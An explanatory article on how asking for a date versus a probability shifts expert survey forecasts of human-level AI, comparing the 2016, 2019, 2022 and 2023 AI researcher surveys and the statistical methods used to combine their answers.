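# Asking for a date or for a probability: how question format changes forecasts of AI progress

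## Three ways to ask when AI will reach a milestone

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when machines will be able to do particular things, from coding a payment website to doing all the work that people do. Governments, companies and researchers use them to judge how soon to prepare. Some forecasters extrapolate from trends in computing power, but many of the best-known figures come from asking people what they expect. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, sent to researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences. Katja Grace led rounds of the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her methodology *FAQ* (2025).

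To find out when people expect AI to reach a milestone, you can name a year and ask how likely the milestone is by then, name a probability and ask in which year the milestone becomes that likely, or name an earlier capability and ask what will follow once AI has it. The choice can change the forecast, even though all three questions draw on the same beliefs. In the 2023 survey, researchers who got the first question gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while those who got the second gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years.

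### One curve, read two ways

People often state a forecast as a single year, but the full forecast is a curve. This curve, called a cumulative distribution and written F(t), gives the probability that the event has happened by year t. It starts near zero and never falls, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031. It may not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the event might never happen.

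In a fixed-years question, the surveyor picks a point on the time axis, say 20 years from now, and the respondent gives the height of this curve there. In a fixed-probabilities question, the surveyor picks a height, say 50%, and the respondent gives the year in which the curve reaches it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, plotted the raw survey answers with years on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis. The fixed-years answers formed three vertical lines and the fixed-probabilities answers three horizontal ones.

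*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey that asked about milestones in two ways. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within each of three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

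Fixed-years questions are a type of date-anchored question, in which forecasters say what they expect by a given date. Fixed-probabilities questions are milestone-anchored, meaning that forecasters estimate when a given capability will arrive.

Suppose a forecaster believes that HLMI has a constant hazard of 5% a year. The hazard is the rate at which the event arrives, given that it has not arrived already. In any short stretch of time, the probability that HLMI is still to come shrinks by 5% of itself per year, so after t years it stands at e^(−0.05t), and

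F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.05t).

For a fixed-years question she puts the year into the formula. Ten years gives F(10) = 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. For a fixed-probabilities question she runs the formula backwards. The curve reaches 50% when e^(−0.05t) equals one half, which is at t = ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 years. Her full set of answers looks like this:

| The surveyor names | She answers |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% |
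| 20 years | 63% |
| 50 years | 92% |
| 10% | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 13.9 years |
| 90% | 46 years |

The six answers are six points on one curve. If she gives probability p for year t, she has to give year t for probability p, because both statements describe the same point. Under this coherence requirement, her answers cannot show a gap between the formats, and a surveyor would reconstruct the same forecast from either half of the table.

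Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported on the first survey round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They call the two formats "logically equivalent", except that the formats sample different points of the curve, but add that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. Psychologists call it a framing effect when a question's wording or format changes the answers although its content stays the same.

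The survey organisers randomly assign each respondent one format throughout, to limit confusion, so they compare groups and do not check individuals for contradictions. Random assignment gives both halves about the same mix of optimists and sceptics. If respondents' beliefs are coherent, two large halves should produce nearly the same curve, and any large difference has to come from the question.

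This also holds without a constant hazard. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His 50% year is 2030, and the middle 80% of his forecast runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. "27% by 2028" is an upward reading of his forecast curve, and "50% by 2030" is a reading across the same curve. The most likely year is a different quantity, and it is a mistake to report it as the year in which he expects the event, since he thinks the event will probably come later.

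Individual forecasters who publish both a probability for a given date and a date for a given probability tend to look sensible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a 30% chance of "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028 and puts the 50% year at early 2031. Parity is the point at which a leading AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. Any such pair of forecasts is coherent as long as the later year has the higher probability, but this pair is also close to what a constant hazard would give. Counting from the spring of 2026, a constant hazard that reaches 30% at the end of 2028 reaches 50% around the middle of 2031.

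The equivalence has one exception. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a milestone will ever arrive cannot name a year by which it is 90% likely to have arrived, but she can still answer every fixed-years question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) dealt with this by splitting the question. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the likely year, assuming this happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050.

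Reading 2050 as the year when AGI becomes more likely than not ignores the condition. A single forecaster who gave exactly those two answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%. If she also gave the panel's 75% year of 2065, her probability would be 60% by then, and it would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

### Starting from an earlier capability, or asking how capable

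A milestone-anchored question can also omit calendar dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then to estimate how likely it is that global technological improvement will speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty.

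These are also points on a cumulative distribution, but time is measured from the arrival of HLMI, so converting them to calendar years also requires a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. Suppose the forecaster with the 5% hazard agrees with the 20% and thinks the speed-up is equally likely whenever HLMI arrives. Her probability that HLMI arrives within ten years and the speed-up follows within two is then 39% × 20%, or about 8%. Someone who expects HLMI much later can agree with the 20% and get a far smaller product. This format therefore helps two people find out whether they disagree about what HLMI would do or only about when it will arrive.

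Many conditional questions still include dates. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked how likely AI progress would be to accelerate more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The formal version of the question counted only an acceleration before 2029. A forecaster's answer therefore depends on both whether they think such AI would cause the acceleration and how soon they expect it to happen, so a low probability could reflect doubt about either.

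In the third form, forecasters estimate what level AI will reach by a fixed date. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The panellists also forecast the year in which a model would reach eight hours.

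Although one is about ability and the other about timing, these questions are as tightly connected as the two survey formats. The record by the end of 2026 is at least eight hours exactly when AI has reached the eight-hour mark by then, so the two events have the same probability. Each task length has its own cumulative distribution over dates, and the curves for longer tasks lie lower. An expert whose midpoint for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours is putting the 3.4-hour curve at 50% on that date. Her answer about eight hours is a point on a lower curve, and it has to be consistent with the other curves. This constrains her less than the 5% example did, because she may expect progress to speed up or slow down between the two levels, but she does need some expectation about its pace.

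### Format, wording and processing

When two published dates for "human-level AI" disagree, the answer format is one of three possible culprits, and reports often run them together.

The wording of the milestone also affects forecasts. Besides HLMI, which concerns every task, the survey organisers asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over every occupation. The two sound nearly identical, but the resulting dates lie decades apart. Grace and colleagues point out that people may see a real difference between tasks and occupations. In addition, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. A gap between question formats is much harder to justify, because the milestone and the assumptions stay the same word for word.

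Analysts have to fit a curve through each respondent's three points and then combine thousands of these curves. The method of combining can shift the date by itself. If the forecaster with the 5% hazard has a colleague who believes in 1%, their 50% years are about 14 and 69 years away. Averaging the two years gives 42, but averaging their probabilities year by year gives a combined curve that crosses 50% after only 28. Both summaries are reasonable and both forecasters are coherent, but the results differ by 14 years.

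Averaging years doesn't work with real data, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median time until a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years. The survey organisers average probabilities instead. Adamczewski prefers the median, which gives the same curve whether you take it over years or over probabilities, though he says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

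The choice of curve matters less. The organisers fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which generally cannot pass through three given points. Adamczewski replaced it with curves that always can, and the combined result barely changed.

Averaging the answers to the two question formats can also hide the difference between them. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged over the two, and the later rounds did the same. The 2023 survey's headline year for HLMI, 2047, therefore combines the answers to both questions and doesn't show that the two halves of the sample disagreed.

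### Why rule-makers should care

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, estimate that framing can move a forecast by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. That is two to three times as long as a government might need to set up a new licensing body, if doing so takes five years. The government would need to know F(5), the chance that the milestone arrives before the body is ready. For the forecaster with the 5% hazard, it is 22%. Another forecaster may share her 50% year, 14 years out, but feel sure that nothing will happen in the next decade, so his F(5) is close to zero. An official who has heard only "about 14 years" cannot tell these two forecasts apart, even though they call for different decisions.

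Ord makes a similar complaint about forecasts that give a single year. On Kokotajlo's curve, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next one and 13% in the one after that. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring the other two.

Sarma and colleagues advise forecasters to build their work around conditional questions, so that officials can see how a decision would change the outlook. They also want governments to decide in advance which observable signs should make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. Governments can follow such a rule without predicting the right year, but they still need a conditional forecast of how much time will be left once the sign appears.

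## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and the studies that repeated its test

Grace and colleagues ran the first round of the survey in May and June 2016. They emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The emails did not mention the topic, because people with strong views about the future of AI might have been more likely to reply.

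Recent surveys of HLMI dates had used the fixed-probabilities format, while psychologists who study forecasting had used the fixed-years format. Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to one of the two. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the fixed-probabilities half was asked when the chance of HLMI existing would reach the usual 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed-years half was asked how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

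The 40 was a typing error. For occupations and narrower tasks the last date was 50 years, and the published paper gives the dates as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither version. The error was useful because 40 years was also the median answer for an even chance of HLMI in the fixed-probabilities half, so the two halves have a date in common. AI Impacts (2022) kept the 40 in its 2022 questionnaire.

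### Same date, different probability

The medians of the two halves can be compared without fitting any curves. The fixed-probabilities half gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, which implies that half of those respondents would put the probability of HLMI within 40 years at 50% or more. If the question format made no difference, the fixed-years half should also have given a median of about 50% for 40 years, but their median was 30%.

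The table makes the same comparison for other milestones, using the medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Milestone | Date in common | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| AI can do the job of an AI researcher | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| AI can do the job of a surgeon | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | 50 years | 10% | 3% |
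| AI can do the job of a shop assistant | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| AI can do the job of a truck driver | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| AI can do the job of a truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 50% |

Truck driving is the exception. Both halves of the respondents gave a 50% chance that it could be automated within ten years, and they differed only on how likely this was within 20 years.

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and many of them follow the truck-driver pattern. For 15 tasks, the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% chance exactly ten years out. The fixed-years half gave a median below 50% at ten years for seven of these, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. The halves differed much more at high probabilities. The fixed-probabilities half expected 28 of the 32 tasks to be 90% likely within 20 years, but the fixed-years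 half gave 90% or more at 20 years for only seven of those 28. People who had to name a date for 90% usually picked one only five or ten years after their date for 50%, while people who had to give a probability for that later date were more cautious.

Grace and colleagues write that they saw framing effects in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. AI Impacts more cautiously reports the gap for "most of the tasks and occupations", and for most of the same questions in the pilots, which used paid online workers from Mechanical Turk. The more cautious claim fits the medians better. For transcribing speech in a noisy room, for example, the half given fixed years was more optimistic, with 65% at ten years against 50% for the other half. Small samples explain some of this unevenness, since each respondent saw only four tasks and a median for one task in one format may rest on a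 dozen people.

### How much shorter the answers were

Grace and colleagues used a regression to estimate how question format affected HLMI dates, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and the region where each respondent had studied as an undergraduate. The outcome variable was the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% point.

The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34. Because the outcome is a logarithm and e^(−0.34) is about 0.71, people with that format gave dates about 29% closer. Someone who would have said 50 years in the other format would have said about 36 in the fixed-probabilities format.

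The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.17, a p-value of 0.044 (just under the usual 0.05 threshold), and a 95% interval from about 1% to 49% shorter. Region had a much larger effect. By the same arithmetic, researchers who had studied in North America gave dates nearly three times as far in the future as those who had studied in Asia. Unlike a gap between randomly drawn halves, though, a regional gap can reflect real disagreement. On HLMI alone, the 2016 regression would be weak evidence of a framing effect. The stronger evidence is that the same tilt appeared across so many questions.

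The team's headline forecast of an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, averages the two formats, and neither half of the sample gave that date. To compare the results with older surveys, AI Impacts used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the older surveys had used that format. Those answers gave 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in the earlier surveys. The averaged date would have made the 2016 researchers look more sceptical than their predecessors partly because half of them had answered in a different format.

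### Two repeats with machine-learning researchers

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the first repeat in late 2019 and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses, 289 of which went into the forecast for human-level AI. They loosened the definition, requiring machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

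Respondents were again assigned a question format at random, and the fixed-probabilities format again produced earlier forecasts. The coefficient was −0.57, with a standard error of 0.195. The paper describes this as 57% shorter, but e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, so the predicted times were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 61% shorter. It overlaps heavily with the 2016 interval, so there is no good reason to think the effect had grown.

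Zhang's team ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not survive a Holm correction, which demands stronger evidence when researchers test many variables at once. The warning is fair for a regression with more than a dozen predictors, but it matters less for question format than for the others, because the researchers assigned only format at random and the 2016 survey had already given reason to expect the direction of the effect.

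They also went back to the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers, with the same format and the original HLMI definition both times. The combined date for this group moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. The two formats tell quite different stories about it:

- The 27 people with fixed probabilities had put the even chance 47 years away in 2016 and put it 40 years away in 2019. In calendar terms they had barely moved, and a test on their answers found no change (p = 0.86).
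- The 22 people with fixed years had given HLMI a 22% chance within 40 years in 2016. In 2019 they gave it 10%, and the same test did find a change (p = 0.03).

The follow-up suggested stable opinion in one question format and markedly more scepticism among researchers in the other. The groups are tiny, so neither trend deserves much trust. Still, the format may affect how opinion seems to change between surveys, as well as how distant the date seems in a single survey.

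The second repeat, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), drew 738 responses, a 17% response rate, from people who had published at the two conferences in 2021. It used the strict 2016 definition of HLMI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the predicted wait until an even chance of HLMI was 29 years among people who named years and 46 years among those who named probabilities. The published date, 2059, falls between the two, at 37 years. Grace had checked only the HLMI question at that point, so this round did not retest the gap for tasks or occupations.

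Twenty-nine years is 37% shorter than 46, so the differences in the three surveys were 29%, 43% and 37%. The first two figures come from regressions on individual answers, but the last comes from comparing two group curves.

The 2022 data also suggest one possible cause of the gap. Some respondents seemed to divide 100% among the three dates, although the probabilities are cumulative. This mistake can happen only in the fixed-years format, and it lowers the later probabilities. AI Impacts removed such answers when the same person had also given logically impossible ones elsewhere, such as probabilities that fell over time. Anyone who made the mistake consistently and left no other trace would have stayed in the data. Nobody has reported how many such people there were, but the mistake seems unlikely to account for a 17-year gap.

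The dates in these surveys record what researchers believed at the time. By the 2023 round, the combined HLMI date had moved earlier, to 2047.

### Ten years as the first answer or the last

Zhang and colleagues also asked about near-term milestones, for which the difference between the two formats was often reversed. The fixed-years questions about tasks had used 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but used 1, 5 and 10 in 2019, so ten years went from the shortest period to the longest.

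For these four tasks, the median answers changed as follows:

| Task | Even chance in: 2016 | Even chance in: 2019 | Chance within 10 years: 2016 | Chance within 10 years: 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good history essay | 7 years | 10 years | 25% | 85% |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 5.5 years | 10 years | 55% | 80% |
| Recognise an object from one image | 8 years | 10 years | 25% | 60% |
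| Write simple Python code | 10 years | 10 years | 50% | 70% |

In 2019, people who were given probabilities and asked for dates gave the same date as in 2016 or a later one. That makes sense, because the 2019 wording was harder to satisfy. It required someone to have achieved the task in public, while the 2016 wording required only that a leading lab could do it. The standard for the essay had also risen from high school to college. Yet people who were given years and asked for probabilities became far more confident. In 2019 they put the chance of the essay at 85% by a date for which the other half's answers implied 50%.

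A likely explanation is that people spread their answers over the boxes they are given, so the first date tends to get a low number and the last a high one, whatever the dates are. If so, a fixed-years answer depends partly on which years the surveyor chooses, and the direction of the gap can too. This interpretation is based on small groups, between 11 and 23 people per cell, who answered three years apart. It also doesn't hold for every task. For winning a top hacking competition, a task new in 2019, the fixed-years half was more sceptical, with 20% at five years against 50% for the other half.

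Zhang and colleagues did not compare the formats on these milestones. They noted that the change in the years asked about kept them from directly comparing the fixed-years answers of 2016 and 2019. They recommended that future research establish why the framing effect occurs and which format yields the most accurate and best-calibrated forecasts.

### A different question: when will AI have experiences?

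The tests described so far concern what AI can do. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both formats to ask about the first AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. Their fixed-years questions used calendar years.

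| Median answer | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The two question formats also produced different long-range forecasts. Researchers asked for years reached 90% by 2100, while those asked for probabilities gave 70% for that date. The gap was wider among the public, where the half asked for years reached 90% by 2075 and the half asked for probabilities gave only 60% for 2100.

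For near dates, the gap between the two question formats disappears or reverses. A straight line between the date-question answers, 10% in 2030 and 50% in 2050, gives about 18% for 2034, but respondents asked for the probability in 2034 said 25% or 30%.

The two formats are hard to compare at the 50% level because the survey asked about no date between 2034 and 2100. A straight line between the 25% given for 2034 and the 70% given for 2100 crosses 50% around 2070, two decades after the 2050 given by the researchers who were asked for dates, but a different assumed curve would cross at a different year. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's three answers, compared the resulting 50% years, and found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88). With more than 600 people in each format, this was a larger test than the one in 2019, and it did not reproduce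 the effect.

The spread of answers suggests that doubters show up more clearly when they can give a low probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, about three-quarters of researchers put the 50% chance at 2100 or earlier. In the fixed-years format, a quarter gave a probability of 30% or less for 2100. Researchers who had to name years could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their dates too early and less reliable.

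In a separate question, the median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, which leaves at most a 75% chance that it ever will. Yet the public's median answer for the year when that chance reaches 90% was 2075. Many of these people gave a year even though no year fit their own beliefs. The HLMI surveys did not include a question that would show how many of their respondents were in the same position.

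### Same direction, unknown accuracy

In three surveys over six years, respondents gave earlier dates for human-level AI when asked to name years for given probabilities than when asked to name probabilities for given years. This pattern is less dependable for near-term tasks and for other subjects, and it may depend on which years the surveyor names. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe also worked on both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both the 2019 survey and the one about subjective experience. Much of the questionnaire was reused as well, so any quirk in its wording would have carried over.

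Judging which format is more accurate requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, which are now known for some of the 2016 tasks. More surveys of the same kind would only compare one set of opinions with another. But if researchers tend to expect AI progress too late, the fixed-probabilities answers will score better simply because they are earlier, just as the fixed-years answers would score better for being later on a subject where experts' forecasts tend to be too early. A fair test would need forecasts on several subjects, with errors in both directions.

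## The 2023 survey: 17 years or 34 years to human-level AI

Grace's team ran a much larger test in October 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, up from two in the original survey. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers they contacted, 2,778 replied. As before, each got one question format at random. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers. The team published the final figures in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

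The combined curve reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, for the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years, in 2057, for the fixed-years half. The headline date of 2047 comes from averaging the answers of both halves with equal weight.

Only 15% of the researchers replied, so they may not represent the field. This affects the dates more than the gap, because both halves of the sample come from the same pool of volunteers. The comparison could be biased if one format had made more people quit partway through, but Grace reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most, with 90% answering, asked for the number of years until AI can do the job of an AI researcher. It used the fixed-probabilities format, so a few respondents may have been unwilling to name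 a year. Even if everyone who skipped it would have named a very distant year, the true median would be only the 56th percentile of the answers given.

### Both halves moved by twelve years

In the 2022 survey, a 50% chance of HLMI was 29 years away for the fixed-probabilities half of respondents and 46 years away for the fixed-years half. By 2023 both figures had fallen by twelve years, so the finding that researchers' timelines shortened sharply between the two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, does not depend on the question format. Grace and colleagues tested the shift for significance only in the fixed-probabilities half (p = 0.0001), but they also point out that the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

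The gap between the halves was 17 years in both rounds, but it grew from 37% to 50% of the fixed-years date. The regressions on the 2016 and 2019 answers assumed that the format multiplies everyone's date by a fixed factor. If that factor had stayed the same between the two rounds, a fixed-years date of 34 years would have corresponded to a fixed-probabilities date of about 21 years, but the actual figure was 17. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the format shifts dates by a factor, by a number of years, or by something in between.

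The 2016 medians also show the size of the effect. That year, the median respondent asked to name a year gave a date 40 years away for a 50% chance of HLMI. In 2023, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. After seven years of progress in AI, the fixed-years half gave roughly the answer that the fixed-probabilities half had given in 2016, though counted from a later date.

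Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon, but AI Impacts had listed none on its blog by January 2026, and Sarma and colleagues were still citing the 2023 date in April 2026. The 2023 gap is therefore the most recent one available from this survey.

### The answers before any processing

The figures of 17 and 34 years come out of a statistical procedure, and a sceptic might suspect that the procedure created the gap. The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show that it did not. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. In the fixed-years half, they were 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. (AI Impacts had again kept 40 years as the last date for HLMI.)

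The two halves share only one date, 20 years. For the comparisons at 10 and 40 years, the table uses linear interpolation between the medians of the fixed-probabilities half.

| Years from the survey | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

The gap between the two curves grows from about 13 percentage points at 10 years to 20 at 20 years and 27 at 40 years. The fixed-years half, who gave probabilities, took twice as long to reach both 10% and 50%. They reached 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40, while the fixed-probabilities half reached them after 5 and 20 years.

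Individual researchers differed by far more than this. Among those who named a year for the 50% chance, the 15th to 85th percentile of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. Among those who gave a probability for 20 years, it ran from 4% to 75%. The respondents do not seem to have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot". With roughly 850 people in each half, differences between individuals mostly average out, but a difference that the question introduces into every answer remains however many people take the survey.

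The gap also appears for milestones that are easier to imagine than HLMI, such as Adamczewski's example of AI doing the job of a retail salesperson. When asked how likely this was by 2043, the median respondent in the fixed-years group said 50%. If the two groups held the same beliefs, about 50% of the fixed-probabilities group should have named 2043 or an earlier year for their 50% point, but about 85% did. The mismatch was larger for 2073. The median fixed-years answer was 90%, but more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier year for their 90% point.

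The fixed-years half also included people who were confident that AI would be able to do a salesperson's job. More than a quarter of the group put the probability at 100% by 2073. For 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

In the gamma curves that the organisers fitted to each person's three answers, the probability that the event arrives around year t is proportional to

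t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ).

The fitting procedure adjusts the gamma curve's shape k and scale θ. When k = 1, the hazard is constant, so the forecaster with the 5% hazard has k = 1 and θ = 20. When k is above 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises towards 1/θ, which suits someone who thinks HLMI is nearly impossible next year but increasingly likely later. When k is below 1, the hazard starts high and falls.

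A gamma curve fits many answers well. Suppose a respondent gave the median answers from the fixed-probabilities half, which were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ of about 17 gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

Suppose another respondent agrees about 5 and 20 years but is much less sure that HLMI will come at all, and puts the 90% point 200 years away. No gamma curve passes through her three points, so the organisers chose the curve with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the curve's at the three points. Here are two candidates, with the squared error in the second-to-last column.

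| | 5 years | 20 years | 200 years | Squared error | Log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Steep curve (k = 1.5, θ ≈ 17) | 10% | 50% | 99.997% | 0.010 | 0.72 |
| Flat curve (k = 0.5, θ ≈ 88) | 26% | 50% | 97% | 0.031 | 0.13 |

The steep curve has a much smaller squared error, although it fits her third answer badly. She gave a one-in-ten chance that HLMI would take more than 200 years. The curve reaches 90% after 53 years and implies about a one-in-34,000 chance that HLMI would take more than 200.

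The rule allows this because a curve cannot rise above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer adds a squared error of at most (1.0 − 0.9)², or 0.01. Undershooting a 10% answer also adds at most 0.01, while a miss at the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data. When the fit was bad, the gamma curve tended to match two points and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent put 90% at 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimates that the rule leads to extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

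He recommends log loss instead. For an answer p and a curve value q, the loss is

−[p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)],

which grows without limit as q approaches 100% while p stays at 90%. The last column of the table shows how far each candidate's total lies above the lowest possible total, the one a curve through all three points would get. By this measure the flat curve is clearly better.

The flaw is real but barely changes the headline forecast. Switching to log loss, or to another standard family of curves such as the Weibull, changed the combined forecast as little as Adamczewski's flexible curves did. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that most people's curves fit acceptably. If 15% of the curves are 20 percentage points off in some year, the average for that year is off by 3 points.

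### Averaging across people

The next step, averaging everyone's probabilities year by year, changes the result more than the choice of curve does.

The fixed-years half of respondents gave probabilities for given years, so one can average their answers without fitting a curve. Their mean answers were 18% for 10 years, 35% for 20 years and 55% for 40 years. A straight line between the last two crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to the published 34. The median answer for 40 years was 50%, so using medians would put the date at 40 years. Most of the difference between 40 and 34 therefore comes from using means instead of medians, and very little comes from the gamma curves.

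The mean and median differ most in the early years. At ten years the mean was 18% and the median 10%. At least 15% of these respondents answered 0%, and at least 15% answered 50% or more. Answers cannot go below 0%, so high answers raise the mean more than low answers can lower it. This affects the survey's often-quoted 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That is four years after the survey, while the median time to a 10% chance was 5 years among respondents who named years and 10 years among those who named probabilities.

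Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, full automation of labour and the four occupations the survey covers. Using medians instead of means gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so the forecast is more concentrated. The choice makes little difference near the middle of the HLMI curve, where his methods give a 50% year very close to the published one. The chart he recommends reaches 50% in 2073, but it pools the HLMI answers with the much later ones about occupations. The choice does matter at the ends of the HLMI curve. The published version, which uses means, reaches 20% in 2031 and does not reach 80% until 2110.

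He also considered a third average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For two forecasters who answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. That seems attractive if the first forecaster does mean one in a thousand. But the method fails on this survey, because a single answer of 0% makes the average 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

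To get round this, Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers, and the geometric mean matched the ordinary mean only when he raised everything below roughly 10% to 10% and lowered everything above roughly 90% to 90%. The published forecast therefore looks as if the organisers did not believe answers more extreme than that, which is odd for a survey that asks half its respondents about the 10% and 90% points. It also treats doubters differently in the two formats. A researcher who thinks HLMI will never happen can write 0% in every box of the fixed-years format, but has to write a very large number of years in the fixed-probabilities format. Some did, and the mean answer for the 50% point was 1,310 years.

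None of these choices can close the gap between the formats, because it already appears in the medians of the raw answers. Better fitting and a different average change the shape of each half's curve, but the two curves still differ.

### What the 2047 date averages

A simplified version shows how the two halves produce the headline. Suppose each half's combined curve has a constant hazard, with the 50% points at 17 and 34 years. The probability that HLMI has *not* arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/17) for one half and 2^(−t/34) for the other. The average of the two curves reaches 50% when these two probabilities add up to 1:

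2^(−t/17) + 2^(−t/34) = 1.

Writing y for 2^(−t/34) turns this into y² + y = 1, so y is about 0.618 and t is about 23.6 years. The published figure was 24. The close match is partly luck, because the real curves do not have constant hazards, but the mechanism is the same. At 23.6 years, the half who named years put the chance of HLMI at 62% and the half who named probabilities put it at 38%, so the average is 50% even though neither half gives that probability.

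The 50% point in this simplified version is not very sensitive to the weights. If the fixed-probabilities half counted twice as much as the other, the 50% point would be 21 years away instead of 24, and if that half counted half as much, 27 years. It would fall in 2040 or 2057 only if we ignored one half entirely.

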